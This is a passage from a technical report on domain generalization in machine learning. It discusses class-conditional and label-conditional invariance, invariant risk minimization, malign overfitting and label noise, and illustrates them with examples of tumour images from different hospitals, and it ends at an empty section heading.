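Class-conditional invariance does not force errors under label shift, because it does not constrain $p(y)$. If an encoder is perfectly accurate and class-conditionally invariant at the 50% and 90% hospitals, the total variation distance between the two distributions $p(z)$ is exactly 0.4. This equals the difference in label proportions, so it is the smallest distance at which the bound allows both errors to be zero.

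Li and colleagues enforce it with two penalties. The first takes each label in turn and measures how far each training domain's distribution of representations lies from the average over the domains:

$$\sum_{y}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert \mu_{i,y}-\bar\mu_{y}\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $\mu_{i,y}$ is a *kernel mean embedding*, an average of many features of the data. Suitable kernels include enough features that two distributions with the same embedding must be identical. The penalty is then zero only if the distributions match, whereas a penalty on plain means can be zero even if they differ.

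The first penalty can overfit when a domain has few examples of a class. The second therefore pools the classes, but gives each the same weight in every domain, regardless of how common it is there. This removes the effect of label shift among the training domains. The second penalty would not be enough alone, because it is zero even when two classes swap feature distributions between domains.

Li and colleagues note that, with class-conditional invariance, the joint distribution of representation and label is the same in a new domain only if the label proportions are the same too. They add that $p(y\mid z)$ usually changes little with the label proportions when the representation is closely tied to the label. At zero training error it does not change at all, because each representation that occurs has only one possible label. It can change more for ambiguous patches, such as those with $z=2$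 in the earlier table of hospitals A and B, where the probability of tumour fell from 0.5 to 0.2 although $p(z\mid y)$ was the same.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues use the term *generalized label shift* when $p(z\mid y)$ is the same in two domains and $p(y)$ may differ. Ordinary label shift requires the *inputs* of each class to have the same distribution in both domains, which a new stain would violate. Generalized label shift requires this only of the representations, so it can still hold if the encoder discards information about the stain.

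Under generalized label shift, matching $p(z)$ does not reduce accuracy once the classes have the right weights. To imitate the 90% hospital with data from the 50% hospital, a developer would weight each tumour patch by 1.8 and each normal patch by 0.2. The weighted data have the same $p(z)$ as the 90% hospital. In domain adaptation, a developer can try to estimate these weights from unlabelled target data. In domain generalization there are no target data, but the training labels are known, so a developer can at least weight the classes to have the same proportions in every training domain.

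When labels are balanced, class-conditional invariance also implies the other two kinds. Lemma 1 of Shui and colleagues assumes that every label is equally common in every training domain and that, for each label, the distributions $p(z\mid y)$ in any two domains are at most $\kappa$ apart. The marginals $p(z)$ are then at most $\kappa$ apart, because each is an equally weighted average of the class distributions. The probabilities $p(y\mid z)$ differ by at most a constant times $\kappa$ on average over the representations that the two domains share. When $\kappa=0$, both $p(z)$ and $p(y\mid z)$ are the same across domains.

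For this exact version, the labels need only have the same proportions in each domain, since $p(z\mid y)$ and $p(y)$ together determine the joint distribution. The approximate version can give a bound too large to be informative, because its constant is proportional to one over the lowest combined density of the classes at any shared representation. With two classes and a lowest value of 0.01, the constant is 300, so $\kappa=0.01$ gives a bound of 3 on a difference between probabilities, which can never exceed 1. A developer can resample the training hospitals to match their label proportions but cannot resample a new hospital, so the lemma does not extend to the new hospital unless its label proportions happen to match.

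Whether class-conditional invariance is reasonable to expect depends on what differs between the domains. In *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Ng, Li and colleagues (2025) treat an image as the product of hidden variables, some of which cause the label and some of which are effects of it. When the label is whether a picture shows a horse, they count defining features such as the head as causes and a saddle as an effect. If only the causes become more or less common, $p(y\mid z)$ can stay the same, and if only the label proportions change, $p(z\mid y)$ can. If saddles become rarer on horses, both distributions will generally change for a representation that includes saddles.

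Ng and colleagues respond by separating the hidden variables according to their causal relation to the label, which requires many varied source domains and unlabelled data from the target. A developer in domain generalization has no target data and must make a cruder choice of which distribution to hold fixed. For tissue images, disease affects how cells look and hospitals differ in their patients, so $p(z\mid y)$ is the natural choice, provided the encoder removes the effect of the stain.

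### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) is the best-known method aimed at label-conditional invariance. It looks for an encoder $h$ for which one head $f$ is the best possible head in every training domain at once:

$$\min_{h,f}\;\sum_{i}R_i(f\circ h)\quad\text{such that } f \text{ minimizes } R_i(f'\circ h) \text{ over all heads } f', \text{ for every } i,$$

where $R_i$ is the expected loss in training domain $i$. With the usual cross-entropy loss and no limit on the form of the head, the best head outputs $p_i(y\mid z)$. One head can then be best everywhere only if these probabilities agree wherever the domains share a representation.

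The exact condition is hard to optimize, so the practical version uses a penalty. As Shui and colleagues describe it, the prediction is the encoder's output times a multiplier $w$ fixed at 1. The penalty is the squared slope of each domain's loss with respect to $w$, averaged over the domains. If the slope is zero, no small rescaling of the predictions would lower that domain's loss.

IRM adds no constraint once the training error is zero. Suppose a head makes no mistakes in any training domain. Wherever a representation occurs, its label is then certain to be the one that the head predicts, so $p_i(y\mid z)$ is 0 or 1 and is the same in every training domain that contains $z$. Label-conditional invariance already holds. The head also minimizes the 0-1 loss in every training domain, because no error can be below zero. (This argument is derived here.)

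In the example from Mahajan and colleagues in the previous section, both encoders allow zero training error, so both satisfy IRM's condition for the 0-1 loss, but only $x_1-x_2$ gives an accurate classifier in the test domain.

The practical penalty likewise nearly vanishes as a network becomes confident about its training examples. For a correct prediction with score $m$, the logistic loss has a slope of size $m/(1+e^m)$ at $w=1$, which is about 0.27 when the score is 1, 0.03 when it is 5 and 0.0005 when it is 10. Vuong and colleagues cite related theoretical results showing that IRM has no significant advantage over ERM when the representation contains all the input's information about the label, or when there are few training domains.

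Label-conditional invariance is a substantive assumption when it must hold across the training and test domains together. If it holds, a head with zero training error predicts the correct label for every test example whose representation also occurs in training. But it doesn't constrain the labels of representations that occur only at the new hospital. Class-conditional invariance rules out such representations for any label seen in training.

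IRM can affect which model training selects when no model can reach zero training error. Shui and colleagues tested it on coloured images of handwritten digits, labelled as 0–4 or 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts the label at most 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the test domain. Plain training favours colour, which predicts the label better than shape does in both training domains but very poorly in the test domain.

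About half the digits are red in all three domains, so colour is marginally invariant even across training and test. It fails the other two conditions, because a red digit has a 90% chance of a positive label in one training domain and 80% in the other, and the share of positives that are red differs in the same way. Test accuracy was 26.8% with ERM, 26.7% with a marginal penalty, 27.1% with a class-conditional penalty and 40.7% with IRM, the label-conditional penalty. Only IRM helped much, though its accuracy varied by about ten points between runs and was still worse than guessing on average. The class-conditional penalty should also have discouraged the use of colour, but the share of positives that are red differed by only 0.1 between the training domains, and the penalty evidently did not outweigh the gain in training accuracy from using colour.

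On ordinary images the ranking is less clear. On PACS, a collection of photos, art, cartoons and sketches in seven classes, Shui and colleagues measured average accuracies of 77.7% for ERM, 79.2% with a marginal penalty, 80.3% with a class-conditional penalty and 72.6% with IRM. Vuong and colleagues measured 85.5% for ERM, 83.6% with the marginal penalty, 82.6% with the class-conditional penalty and 83.5% with IRM. The class-conditional penalty therefore beat ERM only in the first comparison. IRM was behind ERM in both, so its penalty can still affect which model training produces, even though it excludes none of the models with zero training error.

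## Checking the training-error condition

Proposition 2 requires zero training error, and a perfect score on the training examples does not establish this. A developer can check the condition by holding out patches from every training hospital and counting the model's mistakes on them, separately for each hospital and label.

### Counting mistakes on held-out patches

The developer needs to measure each label's error rate separately, because the average error can be low even if the model always gets one class wrong. If 2% of a hospital's patches contain tumour, a model that labels every patch normal has an error of 2% there. At a new hospital where half the patches contain tumour, its error is 50%. If each label's error rate is at most 1% in training, class-conditional invariance keeps those rates the same in every domain, so the error at the new hospital is also at most 1%, whatever share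 of its patches contain tumour.

Counting errors separately for each hospital also tests the invariance premise. If a model misses none of 300 tumour patches at one training hospital and 15 of 300 at another, $p(z\mid y)$ almost certainly differs between the two hospitals.

Suppose the model makes no mistakes on $n$ independent tumour patches from one hospital. If its true error on such patches is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

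$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule for $n$ above 30 to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. The limit is about 1% for 300 patches and 0.1% for 3,000. The limit never reaches zero, so held-out data can support the premise without establishing it exactly.

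The rule gives too low a limit if the developer doesn't account for needing several limits at once or for choosing the model on the same patches. Three hospitals and two labels require six limits. For all six to hold together with 95% confidence, each must be about $4.8/n$, or 1.6% for 300 patches. Choosing the model on the same patches is a bigger problem. A model with a true error of 1% has a 5% chance of making no errors on 300 patches. Among 50 such models whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one makes no errors is about 92%. The developer must therefore calculate the limit from patches that were not used to choose the model.

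Patches from the same slide are not independent either. In the worst case, a model gets every patch on a slide right or every patch wrong, so $n$ is the number of slides. Even if the developer held out all ten slides from one hospital in the tumour benchmark and the model made no mistakes on them, the exact formula would give an upper limit of 26% on the error rate.

### A model of two hospitals

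Many developers train a network until its sample training error is zero. The network often still predicts well on new data from the same domains, which researchers call *benign overfitting*. But Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that fitting every training example can prevent a model from being invariant.

In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is a vector of $d$ numbers:

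$$x = y\,\mu_c + y\,\theta\,\mu_s + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The *core* direction $\mu_c$ has the same relation to the label in every domain. The *spurious* direction $\mu_s$ is perpendicular to it, and its relation to the label depends on a number $\theta$ between −1 and 1. In the tumour task, $\mu_c$ could represent the shape of the cells and $\mu_s$ the colour of the stain. The colour is associated with tumour at a hospital with $\theta=1$, unrelated to the diagnosis at $\theta=0$, and associated with normal tissue at $\theta=-1$. The two directions have lengths $r_c$ and $r_s$. The training data consist of $N_1$ examples from a domain with $\theta_1=1$ and $N_2$ from a domain with another value $\theta_2$, for a total of $N$.

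A linear classifier $w$ predicts the sign of the score $\langle w,x\rangle$. Its error in domain $\theta$ is

$$e_\theta(w) = Q\!\left(\frac{\langle w,\mu_c\rangle+\theta\,\langle w,\mu_s\rangle}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. The *robust error* is the largest value of $e_\theta(w)$ for any $\theta$ from −1 to 1, which is the error at the least favourable hospital.

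If the score is the representation, class-conditional invariance holds only when $\langle w,\mu_s\rangle=0$. For example, when the core term divided by $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$ is 2 and there is no spurious term, the error is 2.3% at every $\theta$. If a violation makes the spurious term as large as the core term, the error is 0.003% at $\theta=1$, 2.3% at $\theta=0$ and 50% at $\theta=-1$.

### What the theorem proves

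The theorem concerns classifiers that separate the training data with a margin. A classifier separates the data with *normalized margin* $\gamma$ if $y\langle w,x\rangle/\lVert w\rVert$ exceeds $\gamma\sqrt{\sigma^2 d}$ for every training example, where $\sqrt{\sigma^2 d}$ is roughly the length of an input. Wald and colleagues require a margin because a sufficiently flexible model could otherwise fit the training data perfectly just by adding an exception for each example.

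Their Theorem 1 takes any $N_1$ and $N_2$ above 65, any $\gamma$ up to $1/(4\sqrt N)$, any target error $\epsilon$ above zero, and any $\theta_2$ above a limit slightly below zero. It states that there are values of $r_c$, $r_s$, $\sigma$ and $d$ for which each of the following has a probability of at least 0.99:

- A two-stage algorithm learns a classifier with robust error below $\epsilon$.
- The average of $y_i x_i$ over all the training examples, used as a classifier, separates them with normalized margin above $1/(4\sqrt N)$.
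- If $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ point in random directions, any classifier that a learning rule produces from the training data and that separates them with normalized margin $\gamma$ has a robust error of at least 1/2.

The last part covers every learning rule, including those that use information about which hospital each example came from. Earlier negative results covered particular methods, such as choosing the classifier with the largest margin.

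A classifier can be invariant and also fit the training data. If $\epsilon$ is below $1/(100N)$, the invariant classifier $w=\mu_c$ labels every training example correctly with probability above 0.99. But no learning rule can reliably distinguish it from the many other classifiers that fit the same examples.

### Why interpolation brings in the spurious feature

The averaging classifier shows how a model can fit its training data by memory. Let $a=(N_1+\theta_2N_2)/N$ be the average value of $\theta$ in the training data. For a training patch from domain $\theta$, the score multiplied by the label is approximately

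$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{N} + r_c^2 + a\,\theta\, r_s^2.$$

The first term arises because the average includes the patch's own noise, so a new patch has only the other two terms. In the proof's setting, the first term is at least 64 times as large as either $r_c^2$ or $r_s^2$, so the classifier labels its training patches correctly almost regardless of the signal.

Now take $N_1=800$, $N_2=100$, $\theta_2=0$, $r_c=1$ and $r_s=2$. For new patches, the average score multiplied by the label is 4.56 at $\theta=1$, 1 at $\theta=0$ and −2.56 at $\theta=-1$. If the noise in the scores is small, the classifier is accurate at both training hospitals and nearly always wrong at the third. (This calculation is derived here.)

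The proof extends the argument to every classifier with the required margin, in two steps.

1. Any $w$ is a weighted sum $\sum_i\beta_i y_i x_i$ of the training examples plus a remainder perpendicular to all of them. The remainder does not affect how well $w$ fits the training data. Because the signal directions are random and $d$ is much larger than $N$, the remainder is also nearly perpendicular to $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$, so it hardly affects predictions on new data.
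2. In high dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the margin of each example depends mainly on its own weight $\beta_i$. The spurious part of $w$ is proportional to the sum of the first hospital's weights plus $\theta_2$ times the sum of the second's. Wald and colleagues show that the margin requirement forces this total to be at least of order $N_1\gamma$. The second hospital's weights can also add to the core part, but only by an amount of order $\sqrt{N_2}$.

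The ratio of the spurious part to the core part is therefore at least of order

$$\frac{\langle w,\mu_s\rangle}{\langle w,\mu_c\rangle}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{r_s^2\,N_1\gamma}{r_c^2\,\sqrt{N_2}}.$$

If the spurious signal is strong enough relative to the core signal, the ratio is at least 1. The error formula then gives an error of at least 1/2 for at least one hospital.

When $\theta_2=0$, removing the spurious part would require the first hospital's weights to add up to zero. At least one weight would then have to be zero or negative, and any example with such a weight would lose its margin.

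### An algorithm that does not interpolate

The two-stage algorithm first splits each hospital's data in half. It then averages $y_i x_i$ over each hospital's first half. Apart from noise, these averages are $w_1=\mu_c+\theta_1\mu_s$ and $w_2=\mu_c+\theta_2\mu_s$.

The algorithm then uses the second halves to choose numbers $v_1$ and $v_2$, and returns the classifier $v_1w_1+v_2w_2$. It chooses them so that the scores agree with the labels as strongly as possible, subject to a limit on their size and the constraint that positive examples have the same average score at both hospitals. With unlimited data, this constraint forces $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2=0$, which removes $\mu_s$. For example, if $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0.5$, the algorithm chooses $v_1=-0.5$ and $v_2=1$, and the classifier is $0.5\mu_c$. The guarantee assumes that $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ differ by more than 0.1, because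 the algorithm can't detect that the colour is spurious if both hospitals have the same value.

The second stage can't memorize its examples because it chooses only two numbers. In the setting of the proof, the classifier in this example even mislabels the patches from the first hospital that it used in the first stage. Their own noise now counts against them, since $v_1$ is negative, and outweighs the core signal. New patches have no such term, so the classifier can label them correctly. (This is also derived here.)

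### Simulations and bird photographs

Wald and colleagues simulated the model with the sample sizes and signal strengths used above, repeating each experiment with 15 random seeds. They compared ERM, their two-stage algorithm and five methods meant to improve performance across domains, including IRM and two methods that match distributions of representations. In low dimensions, the five methods had much lower robust error than ERM. Once $d$ passed about 100, they began to fit the training data perfectly, and as $d$ grew further their robust error rose to that of ERM. IRM became almost identical to ERM. The two-stage algorithm did not fit the training data perfectly, and it learned robust classifiers as $d$ grew.

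They also prove a result that helps explain IRM's behaviour. Suppose a linear classifier can separate the training data, and training combines IRM's practical penalty with a penalty on the size of the weights. As the weight penalty shrinks to zero, the classifier's direction can converge only to one with the largest possible margin. IRM therefore favours the kind of classifier to which the theorem applies.

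The second experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images on artificial backgrounds, where most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The researchers passed 4,795 training images through a fixed pretrained network, converted its 512 outputs into 50 to 2,500 random features, and trained a linear classifier on those features. They penalized the classifier when the share of waterbirds it missed differed between the two backgrounds. This penalty covers one part of class-conditional invariance, since it compares the error for only one label.

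With ordinary training, the penalty reduced the difference when the classifier had fewer than about 1,000 features. Above that number, the classifier interpolated and the penalty had no useful effect. With the two-stage algorithm, the penalty reduced the difference by a modest 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. Both backgrounds were present in training, so the experiment doesn't measure accuracy on a new domain.

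### Why this does not contradict Proposition 2

In the Gaussian model, the training error is never zero because the two classes overlap, but it can be extremely small. If $\langle w,\mu_s\rangle$ is zero, the error is the same at every hospital. A classifier with a low training error and a robust error of 1/2 must therefore violate the invariance premise, so Proposition 2 does not apply to it.

Such a classifier can pass the held-out check at both training hospitals, but its scores on the same held-out patches would show the problem. In the example above, tumour patches score 4.56 on average at one hospital and 1 at the other. On the training patches, memorization raises both averages by the same large amount. The losses at both hospitals can then be close to zero, so a penalty that compares them has almost nothing to correct. Wald and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing invariance on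 held-out data.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that in *some* settings every interpolating rule fails, and those settings are extreme. In the proof, $d$ is at least of order $N^2$. For the tumour benchmark, $N^2$ is about 90 billion, but each colour patch contains only 27,648 numbers. The theorem also covers only linear classifiers, although Wald and colleagues believe it extends to others.

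The signal directions are placed at random, so the learning rule has no prior information about them. The theorem therefore does not cover cases where a developer knows that stain colour is spurious and can remove it before training or vary it artificially.

With equally large hospitals, the theorem also requires $\theta_2$ to be above about −0.01, even at the largest margin it allows. If the colour has the opposite relation to the label at the second hospital ($\theta_2=-1$), the spurious parts cancel in the average of all the examples. In high enough dimensions, that average separates the training data and also has a low robust error. (This report derives both calculations.) Interpolation is therefore less dangerous when the spurious feature's relation to the label differs strongly between the training hospitals.

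*On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) proves that, in another setting, a classifier trained with a suitably adjusted loss can interpolate data with spurious correlations and some wrong labels, while its error on the worst group of examples approaches the share of wrong labels. The proof requires the signal to grow at a certain rate as the dimension increases. The result is compatible with Theorem 1, which does not imply that interpolation fails in every setting.

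### When some labels are wrong

If the recorded labels contain random mistakes, a sample training error of zero is a warning sign. Suppose 1% of the labels in the tumour benchmark were wrong. A classifier that gave every patch its true diagnosis would disagree with about 3,000 of the training labels, so a model that matched every training label must have memorized the wrong ones.

Networks can do this easily. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) describes experiments with a standard image network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with some of the labels corrupted. Accuracy on the given training labels approached 100% at every noise level, but accuracy on correctly labelled test images fell as the noise increased. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the corresponding theoretical point that if even the best possible model has an error of $q$, a model with zero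 sample error has a true error of at least $q$, and guarantees based on the sample error become too weak to be useful.

Wrong labels also affect the held-out check. With two labels, each wrong with probability $q$ regardless of the input, a model whose true error is $e$ disagrees with the recorded labels at a rate of

$$q+(1-2q)\,e.$$

If $q$ is 5%, a perfect model disagrees with 5% of the labels, and a model that disagrees with 8% has a true error of about 3.3%. A developer who knows $q$ can make this correction, and otherwise can ask several experts to relabel the held-out patches. But if even experts with unlimited time could not determine the diagnosis from the patches, the training error cannot be zero and Proposition 2 does not apply.

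Memorizing wrong labels does not always harm predictions in the training domains. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) explains that a model can store the noise in directions that contribute little to its average error there. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) shows that the harm can depend on one setting. For a simple rule that predicts from a weighted average of the training labels, changing that setting takes overfitting from harmful to harmless, then to harmful again but less so than at first.

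A new domain adds a further danger because its inputs may differ in the same directions that the model used to fit wrong labels. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, prove a result of this kind for linear classifiers. Features that predict the true label cannot fit a wrong one, so a model that fits every training label has to put weight on irrelevant features. If 100 irrelevant features each have a weight of 0.02 and a new domain shifts each by 0.5 in the unfavourable direction, the score changes by 1, which reverses every prediction whose score was smaller than 1 in magnitude. In their simulations with noisy labels, more training data improved accuracy in the training domain but reduced it under the shift, because the model had more wrong labels to memorize.

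They found a similar pattern in satellite images. They trained more than 400 networks on data in which the region was correlated with the label, and compared accuracy on the training distribution with accuracy on a shifted test set. Among networks that fitted noisy labels perfectly, those with higher accuracy on the training distribution tended to have lower accuracy on the shifted test set. Among networks that fitted clean labels perfectly, the two accuracies rose together, so a perfect fit was not enough to cause the reversal. The accuracies also rose together, though less closely, among networks that were trained on noisy labels but did not fit all of them, for example because training stopped early.

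## Checking whether invariance extends to a new domain

A developer can compare $p(z\mid y)$ between training hospitals on held-out patches, but Proposition 2 also requires $p(z\mid y)$ to be the same at the new hospital. In each of the two examples below, training error is zero and class-conditional invariance holds exactly across the training domains, yet the classifier makes mistakes in a new domain.

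### A small shift after a perfect match

Shui and colleagues give an example in which the input $x$ is a single number. Suppose that in the first training domain, positives are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and negatives from 1 to 2. In the second, negatives are spread evenly from 3 to 4 and positives from 4 to 5. The encoder outputs $z=x$ for inputs from 0 to 2, $z=x-2$ for inputs from 3 to 4, and $z=5-x$ for inputs above 4 and up to 5. The head predicts positive when $z<1$. The encoder therefore gives each class the same representations in both domains.

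The test domain is the second training domain with both classes shifted by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the same direction. Each class is then a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$ from its original distribution. Shui and colleagues give the resulting error as $\varepsilon$, but some of the shifted inputs fall where their formula doesn't define the encoder. The natural extension is to continue $x-2$ below 3 and $5-x$ above 5. The table shows the result of this extension for $\varepsilon=0.2$ with equally common classes.

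| Domain | x for positives | x for negatives | z for positives | z for negatives | error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 |
| Training 2 | 4 to 5 | 3 to 4 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 |
| Test, shifted left | 3.8 to 4.8 | 2.8 to 3.8 | 0.2 to 1 and 1.8 to 2 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Test, shifted right | 4.2 to 5.2 | 3.2 to 4.2 | −0.2 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 and 1.2 to 2 | 0.1 |

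After a leftward shift, the model misclassifies a fifth of each class, so the error is $\varepsilon$. After a rightward shift, it misclassifies a fifth of the negatives, but the positives that pass 5 get negative values of $z$, which the head still labels correctly, so the error is only $\varepsilon/2$. With other extensions of the encoder, the error can be anywhere from $\varepsilon/2$ to $\varepsilon$ for a shift in either direction.

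Shui and colleagues blame the encoder, which they call "over-matched", and recommend smoother ones. But a lack of smoothness explains only part of the error here. The encoder $|x-2.5|$ has no jumps, matches the two training domains just as exactly and allows zero training error with a threshold of 1.5. The resulting classifier labels everything between 1 and 4 negative, so after a leftward shift it gets all the negatives right and its error is $\varepsilon/2$.

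No classifier with zero training error can do better than that. An input of 3.9 is negative in the second training domain and positive after the leftward shift, so a classifier that fits the training domain must get it wrong in the test domain. (Both calculations are derived here.) In the tumour task, this would mean that a normal patch at one hospital looked identical to a tumour patch at another, a problem that a better encoder can't solve.

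### A match produced by coincidence

In the earlier example from Mahajan and colleagues, a better representation exists, but comparing the training domains makes the worse one look better. In that example, $x_1=s+\alpha$ and $x_2=\alpha$, and the sign of $s$ determines the label. The offset $\alpha$ is 1 and 2 in the training domains and 0 in the test domain. The feature $x_1$ is class-conditionally invariant in training only because the change in $s$ happens to cancel the change in the offset.

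The cancellation does not occur in the test domain, where the classifier based on $x_1$ is only 62.5% accurate. The representation $x_1-x_2$ gives 100% accuracy in all three domains but is not invariant, so a developer selecting the more invariant representation would choose $x_1$.

Leaving out one training domain and testing on it is a common precaution, but it would not help here. A classifier trained on $x_1$ in the first domain alone would score 100% in the second, because $x_1$ has the same distribution for each class in both. The precaution does help in the example from Shui and colleagues. A classifier trained only on their first domain would predict negative for every input above 1, and so misclassify every positive in the second. (These results are derived here.) Leaving out a hospital tests whether a model extends to that hospital, but the next hospital may differ in another way.

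### Conditioning on the stable feature

Mahajan and colleagues propose to compare examples with the same *stable feature*, the part of the input that determines the label in every domain. In the example this is $s$. The representation should then be independent of the domain once $s$ is known:

$$p_a(z\mid s)=p_b(z\mid s).$$

For $s=1.5$, the feature $x_1$ is 2.5 in the first training domain and 3.5 in the second, so it fails this test. The representation $x_1-x_2$ is 1.5 in both, so it passes.

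To apply the test, a developer must know which inputs share a stable feature. Mahajan and colleagues call a set of such inputs an *object* (for example, photographs of one person from several angles). Their training penalty measures the distance between representations of the same object in different domains. In pathology, a laboratory could create an object by scanning the same slide on two scanners.

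When the true pairs are unknown, MatchDG estimates them by repeatedly matching each input with the same-class input from another domain whose representation is nearest. On rotated images of handwritten digits, where the true pairs are known, 29% of its matches were correct.

They also state a proposition for the case where $p(s\mid y)$ is the same in every domain. Class-conditional invariance is then supposed to be enough, because a representation that satisfies it will also be independent of the domain given $s$. In the example above, $p(s\mid y)$ changes between the training domains, so the proposition doesn't apply. Their proof has three steps:

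1. Class-conditional invariance makes $z$ independent of the domain given $y$, and by assumption $s$ is too.
2. They argue from the causal graph that $z$ remains independent of the domain when $s$ is also known.
3. Since $s$ determines $y$, they can drop $y$ from the condition.

Step 2 does not hold for every encoder, as a counterexample derived here shows. Suppose $s$ takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often in both training domains. The encoder can recognize the domain from $x_2$, so let it output $s$ in the first domain, but swap 1 with 2 and −1 with −2 in the second. Then $p(z\mid y)$ is the same in both domains and the training error can be zero, but when $s=1$, the representation is 1 in the first domain and 2 in the second. The proposition therefore needs a further condition that excludes such encoders.

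An experiment by Mahajan and colleagues also shows that class-conditional methods can fail when $p(s\mid y)$ does not change. Each input had a stable feature and a simple one. The stable feature had seven bands of values that alternated between the two labels. A single threshold on the simple feature separated the labels, but the feature was uninformative for 10% of examples in the second training domain and for all examples in the test domain. For each class, the simple feature's distributions in the two training domains were therefore only 0.1 apart, but its test distribution was at least 0.9 away from both.

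Test accuracy was 57.6% with ERM and between 55.9% and 64.7% with three class-conditional methods. When the researchers gave the method information about which examples shared a band, accuracy rose to 77.8%. They conjecture that networks learn the simple feature first and keep it because it nearly satisfies the class-conditional penalty.

Matching objects does not guarantee success in a new domain either. Mahajan and colleagues point out that an encoder trained on images at 0° and one other angle could learn to undo that rotation. It would represent each object identically in both training domains but fail at a third angle.

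The same can happen in the example with offsets. Let the encoder output $x_1-1$ when $x_2$ is below 1.5 and $x_1-2$ otherwise. This equals $s$ in both training domains, so it passes the test exactly and allows zero training error. When the offset is 0, however, it outputs $s-1$. With a threshold of 0, the classifier misses half the positives and its accuracy is 75%. (This is also derived here.)

Mahajan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, their penalty leads to the best classifier under some assumptions. One assumption is that the domain affects each object partly at random, which excludes a fixed rotation or offset. When they trained on digits rotated by 30° and 45° and tested at 0° and 90°, accuracy was 59.7% with ERM and 80.4% with the true pairs, so about a fifth of the predictions were wrong even when the pairs were known.

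### Assumptions about hidden causes

A guarantee for a new domain needs assumptions about what can change there. In the causal model of Vuong and colleagues, introduced earlier, only the causal features $c$ determine the label's probability. Spurious features $v$ and random noise also shape the input, and the distributions of $c$ and $v$ differ between domains. Theorem 3.2 rests on the two assumptions mentioned earlier:

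- *Label-identifiability*: if two sets of causal features can produce the same input, they give the same label probabilities.
- *Causal support*: the training domains together contain every possible value of the causal features.

Label-identifiability ensures that some classifier is optimal in every domain. The example from Shui and colleagues violates it, because the same input has different labels in the training and test domains. Causal support ensures that a model can learn the right prediction for every value of $c$ from the training data. If one type of tumour never appeared in training, a model might have no basis for recognizing it.

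The theorem then requires a classifier that is optimal in every training domain, plus any one of three further conditions:

- *An invariant encoder*: inputs with the same causal features have the same representation, whatever the spurious features and noise, and the representation keeps the label probabilities.
- *Diverse training domains*: every combination of causal and spurious features occurs in training.
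- *Complete augmentation*: the classifier is also optimal after every transformation of the training inputs that leaves the invariant representation unchanged.

With an invariant encoder, the representation depends only on $c$, and the expected loss in domain $e$ is

$$\int p_e(c)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid c)}\big[\ell\big(f(z(c)),y\big)\big]\,dc.$$

Only the weights $p_e(c)$ differ between domains. A head that is optimal in training minimizes the expectation at every value of $c$ that occurs there, and causal support ensures that every value does. The head therefore remains optimal when the weights change. Unlike Proposition 2, this argument still holds when labels are noisy or $p(z\mid y)$ changes. The representation $x_1-x_2$ is an invariant encoder in this sense.

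When the training domains are diverse enough to cover every kind of input, any classifier that is optimal on them is optimal everywhere, so ERM is enough without a special encoder.

A chest X-ray experiment by Mahajan and colleagues shows how accuracy can fall when the training data lack some combinations of label and spurious feature. They moved every image without pneumonia downwards in the training domains but not in the test domain. The training data therefore had no pneumonia-free images in the normal position. With one of three image collections as the test domain, ERM was about 80% accurate on the training domains and 55.1% accurate on the test domain. A model trained on the test domain itself reached 73.8%. The image's position had the same relation to the label in every training domain, so comparing those domains could not reveal that the relation was spurious.

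Complete augmentation, which here would include randomly moving images up and down, can fill such gaps. Vuong and colleagues' method, which combined matching with standard augmentations, reached 64.3% on the same test domain, but it brought no gain over ERM on another of the three collections. They warn that whether a transformation is safe depends on the task, since changing colours is harmless for many objects but can change the meaning of a traffic light.

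Theorem 3.4 gives a condition that every successful encoder must meet. For a given encoder, a head that is optimal in all domains exists if and only if the representation keeps all the information about the invariant features that the input contains. In symbols,

$$I\big(h(X);\,h_c(X)\big)=I\big(X;\,h_c(X)\big),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and $h_c$ is an invariant encoder.

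The feature $x_1$ fails this condition. Examples with $x_1 = 0.5$ are always negative in the two training domains and always positive in the test domain, so no head that receives only $x_1$ can classify them correctly in both the training and test domains.

The phrase "all the information" needs some care. An encoder that outputs only whether $x_1-x_2$ is at least zero allows perfect accuracy in all three domains, although it discards the exact value of $s$. The theorem therefore works only if $h_c$ is the coarsest invariant encoder, which keeps just enough to determine the label probabilities. (This qualification is derived here.)

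The condition excludes unsuitable encoders but doesn't show that a trained classifier will succeed. An encoder that copies its input automatically satisfies the condition, but the head may still use spurious features. Vuong and colleagues suggest that combining several separately trained encoders helps because together they are likely to keep more of the necessary information.

### Support overlap in linear classification

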